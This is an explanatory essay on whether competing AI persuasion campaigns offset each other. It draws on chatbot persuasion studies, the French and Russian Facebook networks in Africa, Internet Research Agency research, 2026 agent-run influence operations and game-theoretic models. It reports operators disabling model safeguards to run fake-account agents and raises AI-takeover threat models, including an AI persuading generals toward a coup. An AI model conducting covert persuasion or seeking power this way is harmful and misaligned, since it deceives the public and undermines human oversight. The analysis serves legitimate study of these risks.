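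Rules about accuracy can have a similar effect. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points instead of about 12, but it reduced belief almost as well as before. If both sides had to follow that rule, the accurate side would gain an advantage. If only the accurate side followed it, the contest would be roughly even, because people in these experiments were poor at detecting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how much people felt the persuader had lied.

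Two chatbots that change beliefs equally can still differ in how much they change what people share. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post, debunking had a large effect on the posts and promoting the conspiracy had little. On a real network, where posts influence other readers, the chatbots could change what people's followers see even if their effects on the people they talked to cancelled out.

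### When people can ignore the persuader

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures opinion change when participants have no choice about seeing the message. The political scientist Ethan Porter expects that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" (quoted in *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Smithsonian magazine).

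Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use by giving 3,160 people access to chatbots for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

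Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A likely reason is that the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it.

If two rival operators each ran a covert chatbot of this kind, their effects would be too small for anyone to easily tell whether they had cancelled out. An AI persuasion swarm, by contrast, can raise a subject without waiting for a user to mention it, but people can scroll past its posts, and it can't count on 14 minutes of anyone's attention.

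A small difference in reach could outweigh a large difference in persuasiveness. Suppose one campaign's AI moves each person it talks to by 13 points and reaches 2% of voters, while its rival's canvassers move each person by seven points and reach 5%. Averaged across all voters, the AI's effect is 0.26 points and the canvassers' is 0.35, so the canvassers have more influence. Hackenburg and colleagues make the general point that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does.

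Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had. They were also more willing to share such arguments and look for more of them, and they felt less animosity towards the other side. A campaign that was open about its use of AI might therefore get a better hearing from opponents than a swarm of AI accounts posing as people.

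### Persuasion that fades

Two equal campaigns may also fail to cancel out because they reach people at different times. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the Harris and Trump experiment, about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. If effects fade at that rate, a campaign that shifts voters by three points one month before an election would retain about one point on polling day. A rival that shifts the same voters by three points the day before the election would be about two points ahead, even though both campaigns were equally persuasive.

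A rival that kept talking to voters until the election would remove that advantage, and AI makes repeated contact cheap. But Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether further conversations sustain persuasion or add to it. Their participants discussed each policy only once or a few times.

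## Rival covert campaigns on real platforms

Investigators have documented one sustained clash between rival covert campaigns on social media, and few people outside the campaigns seem to have noticed it. In the best-studied case of fake accounts arguing for both sides, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran all of the accounts. Campaigns run largely by AI agents appeared in 2026, but no published report describes two of them competing for the same audience. These cases provide very little evidence about how rivalry between covert campaigns affects public opinion, although they show a good deal about how the operators behave.

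### France and Russia in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, Facebook removed three networks of false accounts that targeted Africa and the Middle East. Gleicher and Agranovich (2020), in the company's statement *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, linked one network to people associated with the French military and the other two to people involved in past Internet Research Agency activity. Facebook didn't attribute the first network to the French government or the military itself. Gleicher and Agranovich wrote that Facebook had never before seen two campaigns engage with each other. The removal was also Facebook's first action against a network tied to people associated with a Western government, according to the Associated Press article *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*.

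The French network and one of the Russian networks both targeted the Central African Republic.

| | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 |
| Pages | 6 | 29 |
| Groups | 9 | 7 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 |
| Accounts following at least one page | about 4,700 | about 263,000 |
| Accounts in at least one group | about 1,400 | about 29,000 |
| Advertising | none reported | about $38,000 |
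| Followers of its most popular page or group about the Central African Republic | 34 | over 50,000 |

Every row except the last covers all the countries the networks targeted. One page about Mali had nearly all the French pages' followers, and a Russian page about southern Africa had more than 140,000 followers.

Before removing the accounts, Facebook shared them with the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses online discussion. Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat* (2020) reconstructs how the two sides reacted to each other. The French operators had posted about several subjects until October 2019, when Facebook removed an earlier set of Russian accounts. They then concentrated on accusing Russia of spreading fake news. Early in 2020, the Russian operators created more than 40 new accounts and pages, probably to replace those they had lost. The contest then developed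 in four stages:

1. Both sides posted their own material in the same Facebook groups.
2. They accused each other's accounts of being fake, often correctly, and searched for the original sources of each other's pictures to prove it. The French side also made a cartoon mocking a Russian one.
3. They began sharing each other's posts, and at least four French accounts befriended at least three Russian ones.
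4. In May 2020, a false Russian persona claimed that a false French persona had tried to recruit him to write against Russia.

Graphika couldn't establish why the accounts befriended each other or whether the recruitment attempt really happened.

Each side also used doctored evidence. French accounts reversed a photograph of Russian military medics arriving in Kyrgyzstan and presented it as 1,000 mercenaries landing secretly in Africa. Both sides accused accounts that seem to have belonged to neither network. Russian accounts repeatedly attacked Corbeau News, a local publication critical of Russia, and one posed as a former Corbeau journalist who regretted working there.

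If one campaign praises Russia and another condemns it, their effects on opinion of Russia may offset each other. But if each campaign calls the other's accounts fake and both accuse bystanders, every accusation gives the audience a reason to distrust what it reads online. Trust could therefore fall while average opinion of Russia stayed the same. Graphika predicts that such contests are likely to deepen suspicion and increase polarization, but it had no survey of the audience.

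### Little attention and unequal reach

When both sides posted in the same groups, their posts typically received one like or none. The French network's posts elsewhere usually had fewer than 20 likes or shares, and few users outside the two networks responded. French accounts posted the same item up to 31 times in different groups. The most popular video on their anti-Russian YouTube channel had only 151 views.

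The Russian network did better, partly because it paid for promotion. Ordinary posts on its page about President Faustin-Archange Touadéra received 100 to 300 reactions, while a promoted post received about 3,600. Some of this audience may have been fake, since operators can inflate follower numbers.

With such unequal reach, the two campaigns would have cancelled out only if the French messages had been far more persuasive. The Russian network also supported Touadéra's re-election and attacked his main rival, while the French network avoided electoral politics, so it would have left the Russian electoral message unanswered even with an equal audience. In Mali, the French accounts mainly praised French and Malian troops and attacked jihadist groups, so the two networks confronted each other directly almost entirely in the Central African Republic.

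### One operator on both sides

The French and Russian operators each wanted to discredit the other, but an operator running both sides to divide an audience has no reason to expose its own accounts and can strengthen whichever side is losing. If the two sides have equal and opposite effects, rivals have wasted their money, but an operator who wanted division may have succeeded.

The difference also matters when a platform removes accounts. Removing one of two rival networks leaves the other with less opposition. Facebook's 2019 removals, for example, briefly left the French network with more accounts in the Central African Republic than the Russian one. When a single operator runs both sides, removing its accounts removes both.

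The Internet Research Agency took both sides in American arguments about race and policing. Stewart, Arif and Starbird (2018), in *Examining Trolls and Polarization with a Retweet Network*, mapped where its accounts found an audience. They collected tweets about shootings for nine months, until October 2016, and kept the 248,719 that mentioned Black Lives Matter, Blue Lives Matter or All Lives Matter. They linked accounts that retweeted one another and dropped any account with only one link. An algorithm placed 48.5% of the remaining 22,020 accounts in a left-leaning cluster and 43.2% in a right-leaning one.

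The researchers used a list published by Twitter to find 22 of the agency's accounts in the left-leaning cluster and seven in the right-leaning one. The table shows who retweeted the two most successful accounts on each side. The remaining retweets came from accounts outside both clusters.

| Agency account | Retweets | From the left-leaning cluster | From the right-leaning cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
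| BleepThePolice | 702 | 86.2% | 0.4% |
| Crystal1Johnson | 585 | 76.9% | 0.9% |
| SouthLoneStar | 235 | 0.9% | 94.9% |
| TEN_GOP | 46 | 0% | 95.7% |

The first two were among the ten most retweeted accounts in the left-leaning cluster. *Acting the Part* (Arif, Stewart and Starbird, 2018) examined the same operation's personas, which appealed to both supporters and opponents of Black Lives Matter.

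This placement resembles the simulation in which one adversary gave each community a more extreme version of the view it already favoured, and polarization rose. But a retweet map only records who passed messages on, so it can't establish that anyone's opinion changed. The two clusters might have been just as separate without the agency's accounts.

The agency also didn't serve both sides equally on every subject. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, studied tweets from before the 2016 election and found that conservatives retweeted Russian accounts about 31 times more often than liberals did. Most of those accounts' posts were conservative and favoured Donald Trump. The agency may therefore have been trying to divide Americans on one subject and help a candidate on another.

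### Looking for changes in opinion

Two studies linked survey answers to people's Twitter accounts to test whether Russia's Internet Research Agency changed anyone's views. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) reused surveys from the 2017 experiment that paid partisans to follow an account from the other side. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used surveys taken before and after the 2016 campaign.

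| | Bail and colleagues | Eady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who often used Twitter | 1,496 American Twitter users |
| Period | October to November 2017 | April to November 2016 |
| Contact with the agency | Interactions, such as liking a post or following an account | Posts that appeared in a person's feed |
| Outcomes | Dislike of the other party, political views and accounts followed | Political views, how far apart the candidates seemed, and voting |
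| Result | No significant effect on any of six measures | No meaningful relationship with any outcome |

Both groups found that the agency mostly reached people who were unlikely to change their minds. Those who interacted with its accounts in 2017 tended to be very interested in politics and to follow politicians and commentators from their own party. In 2016, strong Republicans received about nine times as many of its posts as Democrats or independents. The posts were also a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the election campaign, participants' feeds contained an average of about four a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. A few people who received many of the agency's posts raised its average, and the typical participant received none.

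### What the null results can rule out

Bail and colleagues' main comparison found no effect, but it could have missed a small one. It compared 44 people who first interacted with the agency during the month with 1,106 who never had, and a simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. A second test, covering up to two years, included 213 people who had interacted with the agency, which reduces the margin to about 0.15. It also found no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

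Eady and colleagues ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of political views and perceived polarization. That would exclude an effect as large as the single open chatbot conversation had in the eight-week experiment, but not one as small as the covert chatbot had. Their best estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A shift at either end of that range could decide a very close state.

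Averages can also understate a campaign's effects when one operator argues for both sides. Eady and colleagues measured whether people's political views moved towards Trump's positions. If the agency had pushed conservatives towards those positions and liberals away from them, the two effects would have partly offset each other in that measure. Strong Republicans received most of the posts, so the estimates mostly describe them and provide little evidence about the left-leaning users who retweeted BleepThePolice.

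Bail and colleagues avoided this problem by counting any movement toward a person's own end of the scale as polarization, whichever party the person supported. They also measured dislike of the other party by asking people to rate it and to say whether they would be unhappy if one of its members married into their family. Their study is the better test of whether the agency divided people, although few of its participants had any contact with the agency.

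The researchers found no sign that either of the agency's two sides had an effect, so neither study is evidence that the sides cancelled out. Both studies covered only Twitter and were observational, so people who encountered the agency's posts may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign can also have an effect through the domestic reaction to it, for instance if news of Russian interference makes people doubt that elections are fair.

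### Campaigns run by AI agents in 2026

In September 2026, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described influence campaigns in which AI agents did most of the work. It reported that the operators downloaded Chinese AI models and used them to build hundreds of agents. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that these agents opened false accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with coordinated posts. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

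*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a shorter, republished version of the article, describes the campaigns as crude. Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed and traced two others to private Israeli companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. The Russian network in Africa had more than three times as many followers by 2020, with 61 Facebook accounts and some paid advertising, although the two figures come from different platforms and countries.

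One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, had agents comment on posts about Israel's national elections. Some of the agents' posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), however, the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents as defensive research. He also said the agents attracted little engagement.

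IntelEye's case also shows that an operator posting on both sides may not want division. A company could post the same things to test what its agents can do, or to get responses from as many people as possible.

None of this reporting describes rival agent-run campaigns reaching the same audience. The Iranian accounts addressed Americans and IntelEye's addressed people following an Israeli election, while the republished version of the article doesn't identify the Chinese campaign's audience. In the conflict with Iran, the United States and Israel did not appear to be running a campaign like that of the pro-Iran groups, according to analysts quoted in PBS's *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*. Iran's restrictions on internet access would also make it hard for the two countries to reach ordinary Iranians.

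Rival campaigns may still have interacted without anyone reporting it. Investigators recognized the clash between the French and Russian networks because Facebook had identified the accounts on both sides. An outsider who had identified only one side would have seen its accounts arguing with what looked like ordinary users.

### Whether these campaigns were swarms

A month after the New York Times article, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) stated that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the article, because a campaign can automate every task without being a swarm. The paper lists five properties that a swarm must have, and public reporting on the 2026 campaigns gives stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

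| Property | Evidence from the 2026 campaigns |
|---|---|
| Many agents | Hundreds, according to officials and researchers |
| Lasting identities or roles | Some: the Iranian accounts posed as particular kinds of Americans and gained followers |
| Coordination | Officials say agents coordinated their messages |
| Adaptation | Meta says such systems can adapt content, but no report documents a campaign learning from its audience |
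| Dividing up tasks among the agents | None reported |

If the agents didn't adapt, they would be closer to the fixed zealots of the mathematical models than to a skilled persuader. Their scale is also in doubt, since IntelEye says about 1,000 of its accounts worked. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, who haven't published the data other researchers would need to check how independently the agents acted.

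Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to run campaigns together before fully autonomous swarms appear. People would supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, while AI would supply translation, variety and volume. Some state propagandists already work this way. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor at Russia's Sputnik Moldova who used it to write articles. DiResta says it is still uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

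Better detection may reveal more activity without showing how autonomous it is. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined a detector of AI-written text with patterns across users, times and topics. The method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. But a person with a chatbot and a list of accounts could produce the same patterns as a group of autonomous agents.

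Schroeder and colleagues consider Mali especially exposed to future campaigns, because domestic and foreign groups already compete there to shape what people believe and few institutions check their claims. Rival messages in such a country may not reach the same people. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that only about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. Online stories often reach others through radio or word of mouth. A false claim might spread offline while the rebuttal stayed online, so two campaigns that looked evenly matched on Facebook could still have very unequal effects across the country.

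## What rival political elites would do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, works out mathematically which distribution of opinion a political elite would choose if it could pay to change people's views. An elite is any group that can govern and run persuasion campaigns, such as a party's leadership. In the model, an elite without a rival keeps the public close to evenly split, so that a small shift in opinion is enough to change policy. If a rival may take power, the elite has a reason to build a large majority instead, but only while persuasion is expensive enough to protect that majority from the rival.

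### An elite that may change its mind

In the model, the public is divided between two policies, 0 and 1, and *p* is the share that supports policy 1. The governing elite can enact policy 1 if *p* is above ½, policy 0 if *p* is below ½, and either if *p* is exactly ½. The policy it wants in each period depends on circumstances. For example, it might want higher tariffs in some economic conditions and lower ones in others. It wants policy 1 with probability *π*, and getting the policy it wants is worth *H* to it.

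Before enacting a policy, the elite can pay to change *p*. The cost rises faster than the distance, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. Suppose that moving opinion by *x* costs *kx*² and that *H* is 1. In a final period, the elite pays only if most people oppose the policy it wants, and it moves opinion only as far as ½. The furthest move worth paying for is the one that costs exactly 1:

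*k*Δ² = 1, so Δ = 1/√*k*

With *k* = 16, Δ is 0.25. The elite would pay 0.64 to lower support from 70% to 50%, but not the 1.44 needed to lower it from 80% to 50%.

If another period follows, the elite has a reason to act early. Suppose support for policy 1 is 70%, and the elite wants policy 1 now but is equally likely to want either policy next time. Leaving support at 70% means a 50% chance of having to pay 0.64 later, an expected cost of 0.32. If it lowers support to *q* now, and weighs both periods equally, its total expected cost is

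16(0.7 − *q*)² + ½ × 16(*q* − 0.5)²

This is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is about 0.63. The elite therefore spends money to reduce support for a policy it currently favours.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves support away from ½, however many periods follow, and that support stays there once it reaches ½. Cheaper persuasion makes each move towards ½ at least as large. This "polarization pull" comes from the elite's uncertainty about its own future aims. An elite certain to want policy 1 forever would have no reason to weaken an existing majority for it.

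### A rival who may take power

In the version with two elites, A and B take turns governing, and only the one in power can move public opinion. They always want opposite policies, so if circumstances make A want higher tariffs, B wants lower ones. This makes an even split in opinion risky for A, because when B's turn comes, it can enact whichever policy it likes without having to persuade anyone.

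In a final period, B will overturn a majority only if support is less than Δ from ½. If A leaves support for policy 1 at ½ + Δ or higher, B will leave policy 1 in place. Kunievsky calls the positions at ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ semi-locks. A semi-lock protects a policy even if A later wants the other one. If circumstances change and A comes to want policy 0, B will want policy 1 and will already have it.

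The table shows A's choices when *k* is 16, support starts at 70%, A wants policy 1 now, and *π* is ½.

| A's choice | Value to A now | Expected value next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 70% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move it to 50% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Move it to 75% (semi-lock) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.46 |
| Move it to 25% (semi-lock) | −3.24 | 0.5 | −2.74 |

A does best by raising support to 75%. From the same starting point, an elite with no rival would have lowered it to 63%.

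### Cheaper persuasion and safe majorities

Cheaper persuasion lets B overturn larger majorities, so A needs a larger one to be safe. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, no majority is large enough. The next table shows the example at four costs of persuasion.

| *k* | Furthest move B would pay for | Safe levels of support | What A does from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | Up to 40%, or 60% and above | Nothing, because 70% is already safe |
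| 16 | 0.25 | Up to 25%, or 75% and above | Raises support to 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | Only 0% and 100% | Raises support to 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | None | Nothing, and B moves support to 50% if it wants policy 0 |

In this example, falling costs first make the public more united, then more evenly divided once *k* drops below 4. This agrees with Kunievsky's analysis of the two-period game, in which lower costs move the safe positions towards the ends of the scale. An elite that still finds a safe position worth reaching therefore chooses a more united public.

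Kunievsky also computed equilibria for a contest lasting 600 periods, using the same form of cost. Because each elite also considers later periods, 1/√*k* is only a rough guide to what a rival will pay. When persuasion was expensive, neither elite acted across wide ranges of opinion, and a united public could stay united. As persuasion became cheaper, opinion was pulled more strongly towards an even split, and at low cost it converged on ½ because neither elite could deter the other.

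When the cost of persuasion was relatively high (*k* = 10) and *π* was ½, elites were more likely to enlarge a majority that agreed with them and to push opinion towards an even split when the majority disagreed. Higher stakes (*H*) generally strengthened the push towards an even split. This fits the two-period formula, in which Δ = √(*H*/*k*), so doubling *H* affects the safe positions in the same way as halving *k*.

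In this model, therefore, competition between elites limits polarization only while persuasion remains fairly expensive. If AI made persuasion cheap enough for both sides, two rival elites would leave the public as evenly split as a single elite would.

It is uncertain whether AI will make it cheaper to change public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that changing opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult even if AI is widely used. In Kunievsky's model, opinion also stays where an elite moves it, whereas most of the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations disappeared within months. If opinion drifts back, an elite would have to keep spending to maintain either a safe majority or an even split.

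### Narrow majorities and hostile camps

Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split, using ½ − |*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share holding one of two possible opinions. This ranks populations in the same order as variance does, but it ignores how strongly people hold their views. On a scale from −1 to +1, a public split evenly between −0.05 and +0.05 scores the same as one split evenly between −1 and +1.

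An elite that wants to be able to change policy cheaply should prefer the mildly divided public, because people with weak views are probably easier to persuade. The model can't represent that preference, since its persuasion costs depend only on how many people change sides. Its result is therefore better evidence that elites would want narrow majorities than that they would want hostile camps. Kunievsky notes that other measures of polarization cover the distance between parties and dislike of opponents, and presents the model's measure as a convenient choice when there are only two options.

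Kunievsky's measure of polarization can also conflict with others. Walter's chatbot moved liberals and conservatives towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which Walter counts as reducing polarization. But if those people then had to vote yes or no, they might split almost evenly, which is maximum polarization in Kunievsky's model.

An even split gives the governing elite a free choice only because the voting rule requires just a bare majority and lets the elite decide ties. Under the 60% rule in Stewart and colleagues' voting game, the same split would be a deadlock. The model also lets only one elite campaign at a time, so it describes alternating governments better than it describes two AI persuasion swarms posting on the same day.

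### Rivals who can only reveal information

In Kunievsky's model, elites can buy support for either policy, whatever the facts are. In Bayesian persuasion, another branch of economic theory, a persuader can influence people only by giving them information. The persuader chooses how to investigate a question, for instance by commissioning a particular study, but can't falsify the result. The audience knows how the study works and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

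*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) gives the example of lobbyists trying to influence a politician's vote on a climate bill. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 30% chance that climate change is a serious threat, and will vote for the bill if that estimate reaches 50%. An environmental lobbyist could commission a study that always reports a serious threat when there is one, and also does so three times in seven when there isn't. The study would report a threat 60% of the time, and each such report would raise the politician's estimate to 50%, so the bill would have a 60% chance of passing.

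A corporate lobbyist who opposes the bill can respond with a study that settles the question, which cuts that chance to 30%. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so whenever doubt helps one lobbyist, the other does better by revealing everything. Ravindran and Cui prove that when there are two possible states of the world, as here, the politician learns the truth in every equilibrium unless the lobbyists don't care what the politician learns. Without the campaigns the politician would have remained uncertain, so their effects on beliefs don't cancel out.

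This result doesn't extend to every kind of competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. The condition for rivals always to reveal at least as much as they would by colluding is, roughly, that each can add any information to what the others disclose. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), persuaders can choose any kind of study, including one whose results depend on a rival's, and more competition tends to produce more information. Ravindran and Cui find that independent studies are enough when interests are exactly opposed, but that competition can reduce information if each side has very few kinds of study to choose from.

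In Wu and Ye's laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, two competing persuaders who took turns revealed more information in total than a single persuader did.

But political rivals often know different things. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study persuaders who can each reveal only their own part of the truth, like candidates who know their own weaknesses. Suppose two candidates, A and B, each have a 40% chance of being competent. A voter picks whichever seems more likely to be competent, tosses a coin if they seem equally likely, and picks neither if both seem less than 50% likely. If B is honest, an honest A wins 32% of the time. If A instead exaggerates until a favourable report leaves the voter only 50% sure that A is competent, A loses whenever B is competent but wins 48% of the time overall, so it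 is not an equilibrium for both to be honest.

Teja and colleagues show that the audience can restore honesty by committing in advance to a rule for how it will respond to what it hears. A single employer choosing between job applicants might be able to commit to such a rule, but millions of voters probably couldn't. More rivals could also help. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader reveals more about its own proposal as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

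*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers AI agents whose goals all differ from the user's. In its simulations, competition between the agents reliably made the user better off if some weighted mix of their goals was close to the user's. Two campaigns that both wanted to hide the same fact from voters might not meet that condition.

An AI persuasion swarm can also invent evidence and pose as many independent sources, whereas the theory assumes persuaders can do neither. In Costello and colleagues' study, a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it about as much as one arguing against it lowered their belief. That result is closer to Kunievsky's assumption that persuaders can pay to shift opinion in either direction.

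### Rival explanations of the same facts

People who have all the facts may still need help interpreting them. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), persuaders can't change the evidence but can offer stories about what it means, and people accept the story that makes the evidence most likely. For example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In this example, all five count equally, so the next company has a 57% chance of success. A persuader can raise the investor's estimate to 80% by arguing that only the last three count. That story is false, but it fits the record better, because the record has an 8.3% probability if only the last three count and 1.7% if all five do.

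Competition pushes persuaders towards stories that fit the record even better. The story that fits best is that the record was bound to happen, whatever the entrepreneur's ability. An investor who accepts that story learns nothing from the record and returns to the 50% estimate she would have made without it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competing persuaders often "neutralize the data", so beliefs stay close to where they began.

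This is a kind of cancellation, but it removes the effect of the evidence as well as that of the persuaders. Two groups that started far apart would stay apart even if the evidence should have brought them together. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader facing different kinds of people does better with tailored, private messages, which a swarm could supply. The economist Atulya Jain shows that full disclosure can backfire when people might misinterpret what they learn, so even an honest source may need to be careful about how much it reveals.

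People may also prefer a story because it is comforting. In Eliaz and Spiegler's *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2026), audiences choose news outlets that let them expect good things. In one example, people decide whether to invest in a business, and their costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When conditions are good, investing gives them a 50% chance of a prize worth 1, so anyone with a cost below ½ should invest.

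Competing outlets report the conditions accurately, but only people with costs below ⅓ accept that success depends on both conditions and their own choices. The rest adopt the story that success depends on conditions alone, which lets them hope for success without ever investing. Those with costs between ⅓ and ½, a sixth of the population, miss a worthwhile opportunity. People still disagree about whether investing makes any difference, even though they all have full information about conditions.

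## What competition changes in threat models of AI persuasion

A rival campaign would prevent some of the feared dangers of mass AI persuasion and make others worse. It helps most when the danger is that one group wins over almost everybody, and least when fake accounts do harm just by being there, because a second campaign adds more of them.

### One group captures public opinion

The most familiar fear is that a government, party or company with far better persuasion tools than anyone else could win over most of the public. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case, in which a small group uses exclusive access to advanced AI to seize power. The AI could help with propaganda, political strategy and finding legal weaknesses in a constitution.

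A rival with similar AI would end the exclusive access, so competition directly addresses this danger. In the naming game, a committed group that would have converted everyone alone failed against an equal opponent. But a rival's propaganda can only stop a takeover that depends on public support. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and a group that used AI to take control of military robots might not need to persuade many people.

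In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) accepted that equally powerful persuasion tools might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but doubted that rivals would stay equal. A large movement has more money and data for building the tools, and the tools improve with use, so an early lead could grow until a few powerful ideologies had displaced the rest. Kokotajlo expected tools and defences to improve gradually, leaving public reasoning worse but not ruined.

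### Rivals hold on to their own supporters

Kokotajlo also expects ideological groups to use these tools on their own believers, to protect them from rival ideas. A rival campaign wouldn't prevent this and might cause it. Parents who fear that the other side's AI will manipulate their children have a motive to restrict them to AI systems that share the family's views. Each camp could then stay the same size for decades while its members became almost impossible to reach with opposing arguments.

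When chatbots in the experiments argued for what people already believed, people's attitudes changed little. The main risk is therefore probably that people lose contact with the other side, not that they become more convinced of their own. But those conversations lasted minutes, and an AI tutor or companion might talk with someone for years.

Schroeder and colleagues describe how a single operator could make agreement between communities harder by using a swarm of AI agents to give each community its own misleading account of events, adapted to its language and cultural references. Competing campaigns could have the same effect if each addressed only its own supporters.

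### Rivals block decisions

Competition causes deadlock rather than preventing it. In the voting games, no group reached a decision when both sides had bots. If rival campaigns blocked a law on dangerous AI, for example, people who wanted no law would get their way, even if most people supported some version of the law.

Kokotajlo worries about this kind of failure because it could come when societies have large new problems to solve together, including AI safety. A few years of deadlock might matter far more for a technology that changes every few months than for an ordinary tax dispute.

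### Harms that need no change of opinion

Several of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues predict could occur even if nobody changed their mind about a policy. One is false consensus, where a swarm makes a view look widely shared. This can influence people because they judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think. Suppose 1,000 real people each post once about a proposal and 60% of them favour it. The table shows what a reader would see if each campaign added 2,000 posts from fake accounts.

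| | Posts in favour | Posts against | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Only the campaign in favour | 2,600 | 400 | 87% |
| Both campaigns | 2,600 | 2,400 | 52% |

The rival campaign stops opinion from looking like a false landslide, but it makes a clear majority look like a near tie. It also raises the share of fake posts from 67% to 80%. Schroeder and colleagues note that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently, and neither campaign's posts are independent judgements.

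Harassment is another of these harms. Thousands of AI personas could send a journalist or politician abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the target's replies. By the time investigators recognize the campaign, the target may have left public life. A rival swarm can't undo that, though it could drive out someone on the other side. Average opinion might then stay the same even as both sides lose people willing to speak for them.

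Trust could also fall faster with two campaigns than with one. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to trust platforms and other users less once they learn that much online speech is AI-generated. Some operators may even want investigators to expose them, because exposure can cause as much confusion as successful deception. Rival campaigns have a motive to expose each other, and the French and Russian networks in Africa accused real accounts as well as each other's fake ones.

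Opposed campaigns can push opinion in the same direction. If each party's swarm claims that courts and election officials favour the other party, confidence in those institutions falls on both sides. Schroeder and colleagues warn that such doubts could make it easier for a government to postpone an election or for politicians to reject a certified result. They also see a possible benefit, since people who distrust anonymous posts may return to accountable journalism.

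### An AI system persuades people to act for it

Most campaigns have a human operator with a political or commercial aim. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) worries more about AI systems that use persuasion to take power themselves. Linch expects persuasion beyond the best human level to be important in many of the earliest ways this could happen.

Such a system might need to influence only a few people, such as military officers or company executives, so average public opinion would hardly matter. It could also work by changing what those people expect each other to do. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup has a reason to join it, and if enough generals believe this, it becomes true. A second AI could correct the false belief, but only if it could reach the generals and they trusted it.

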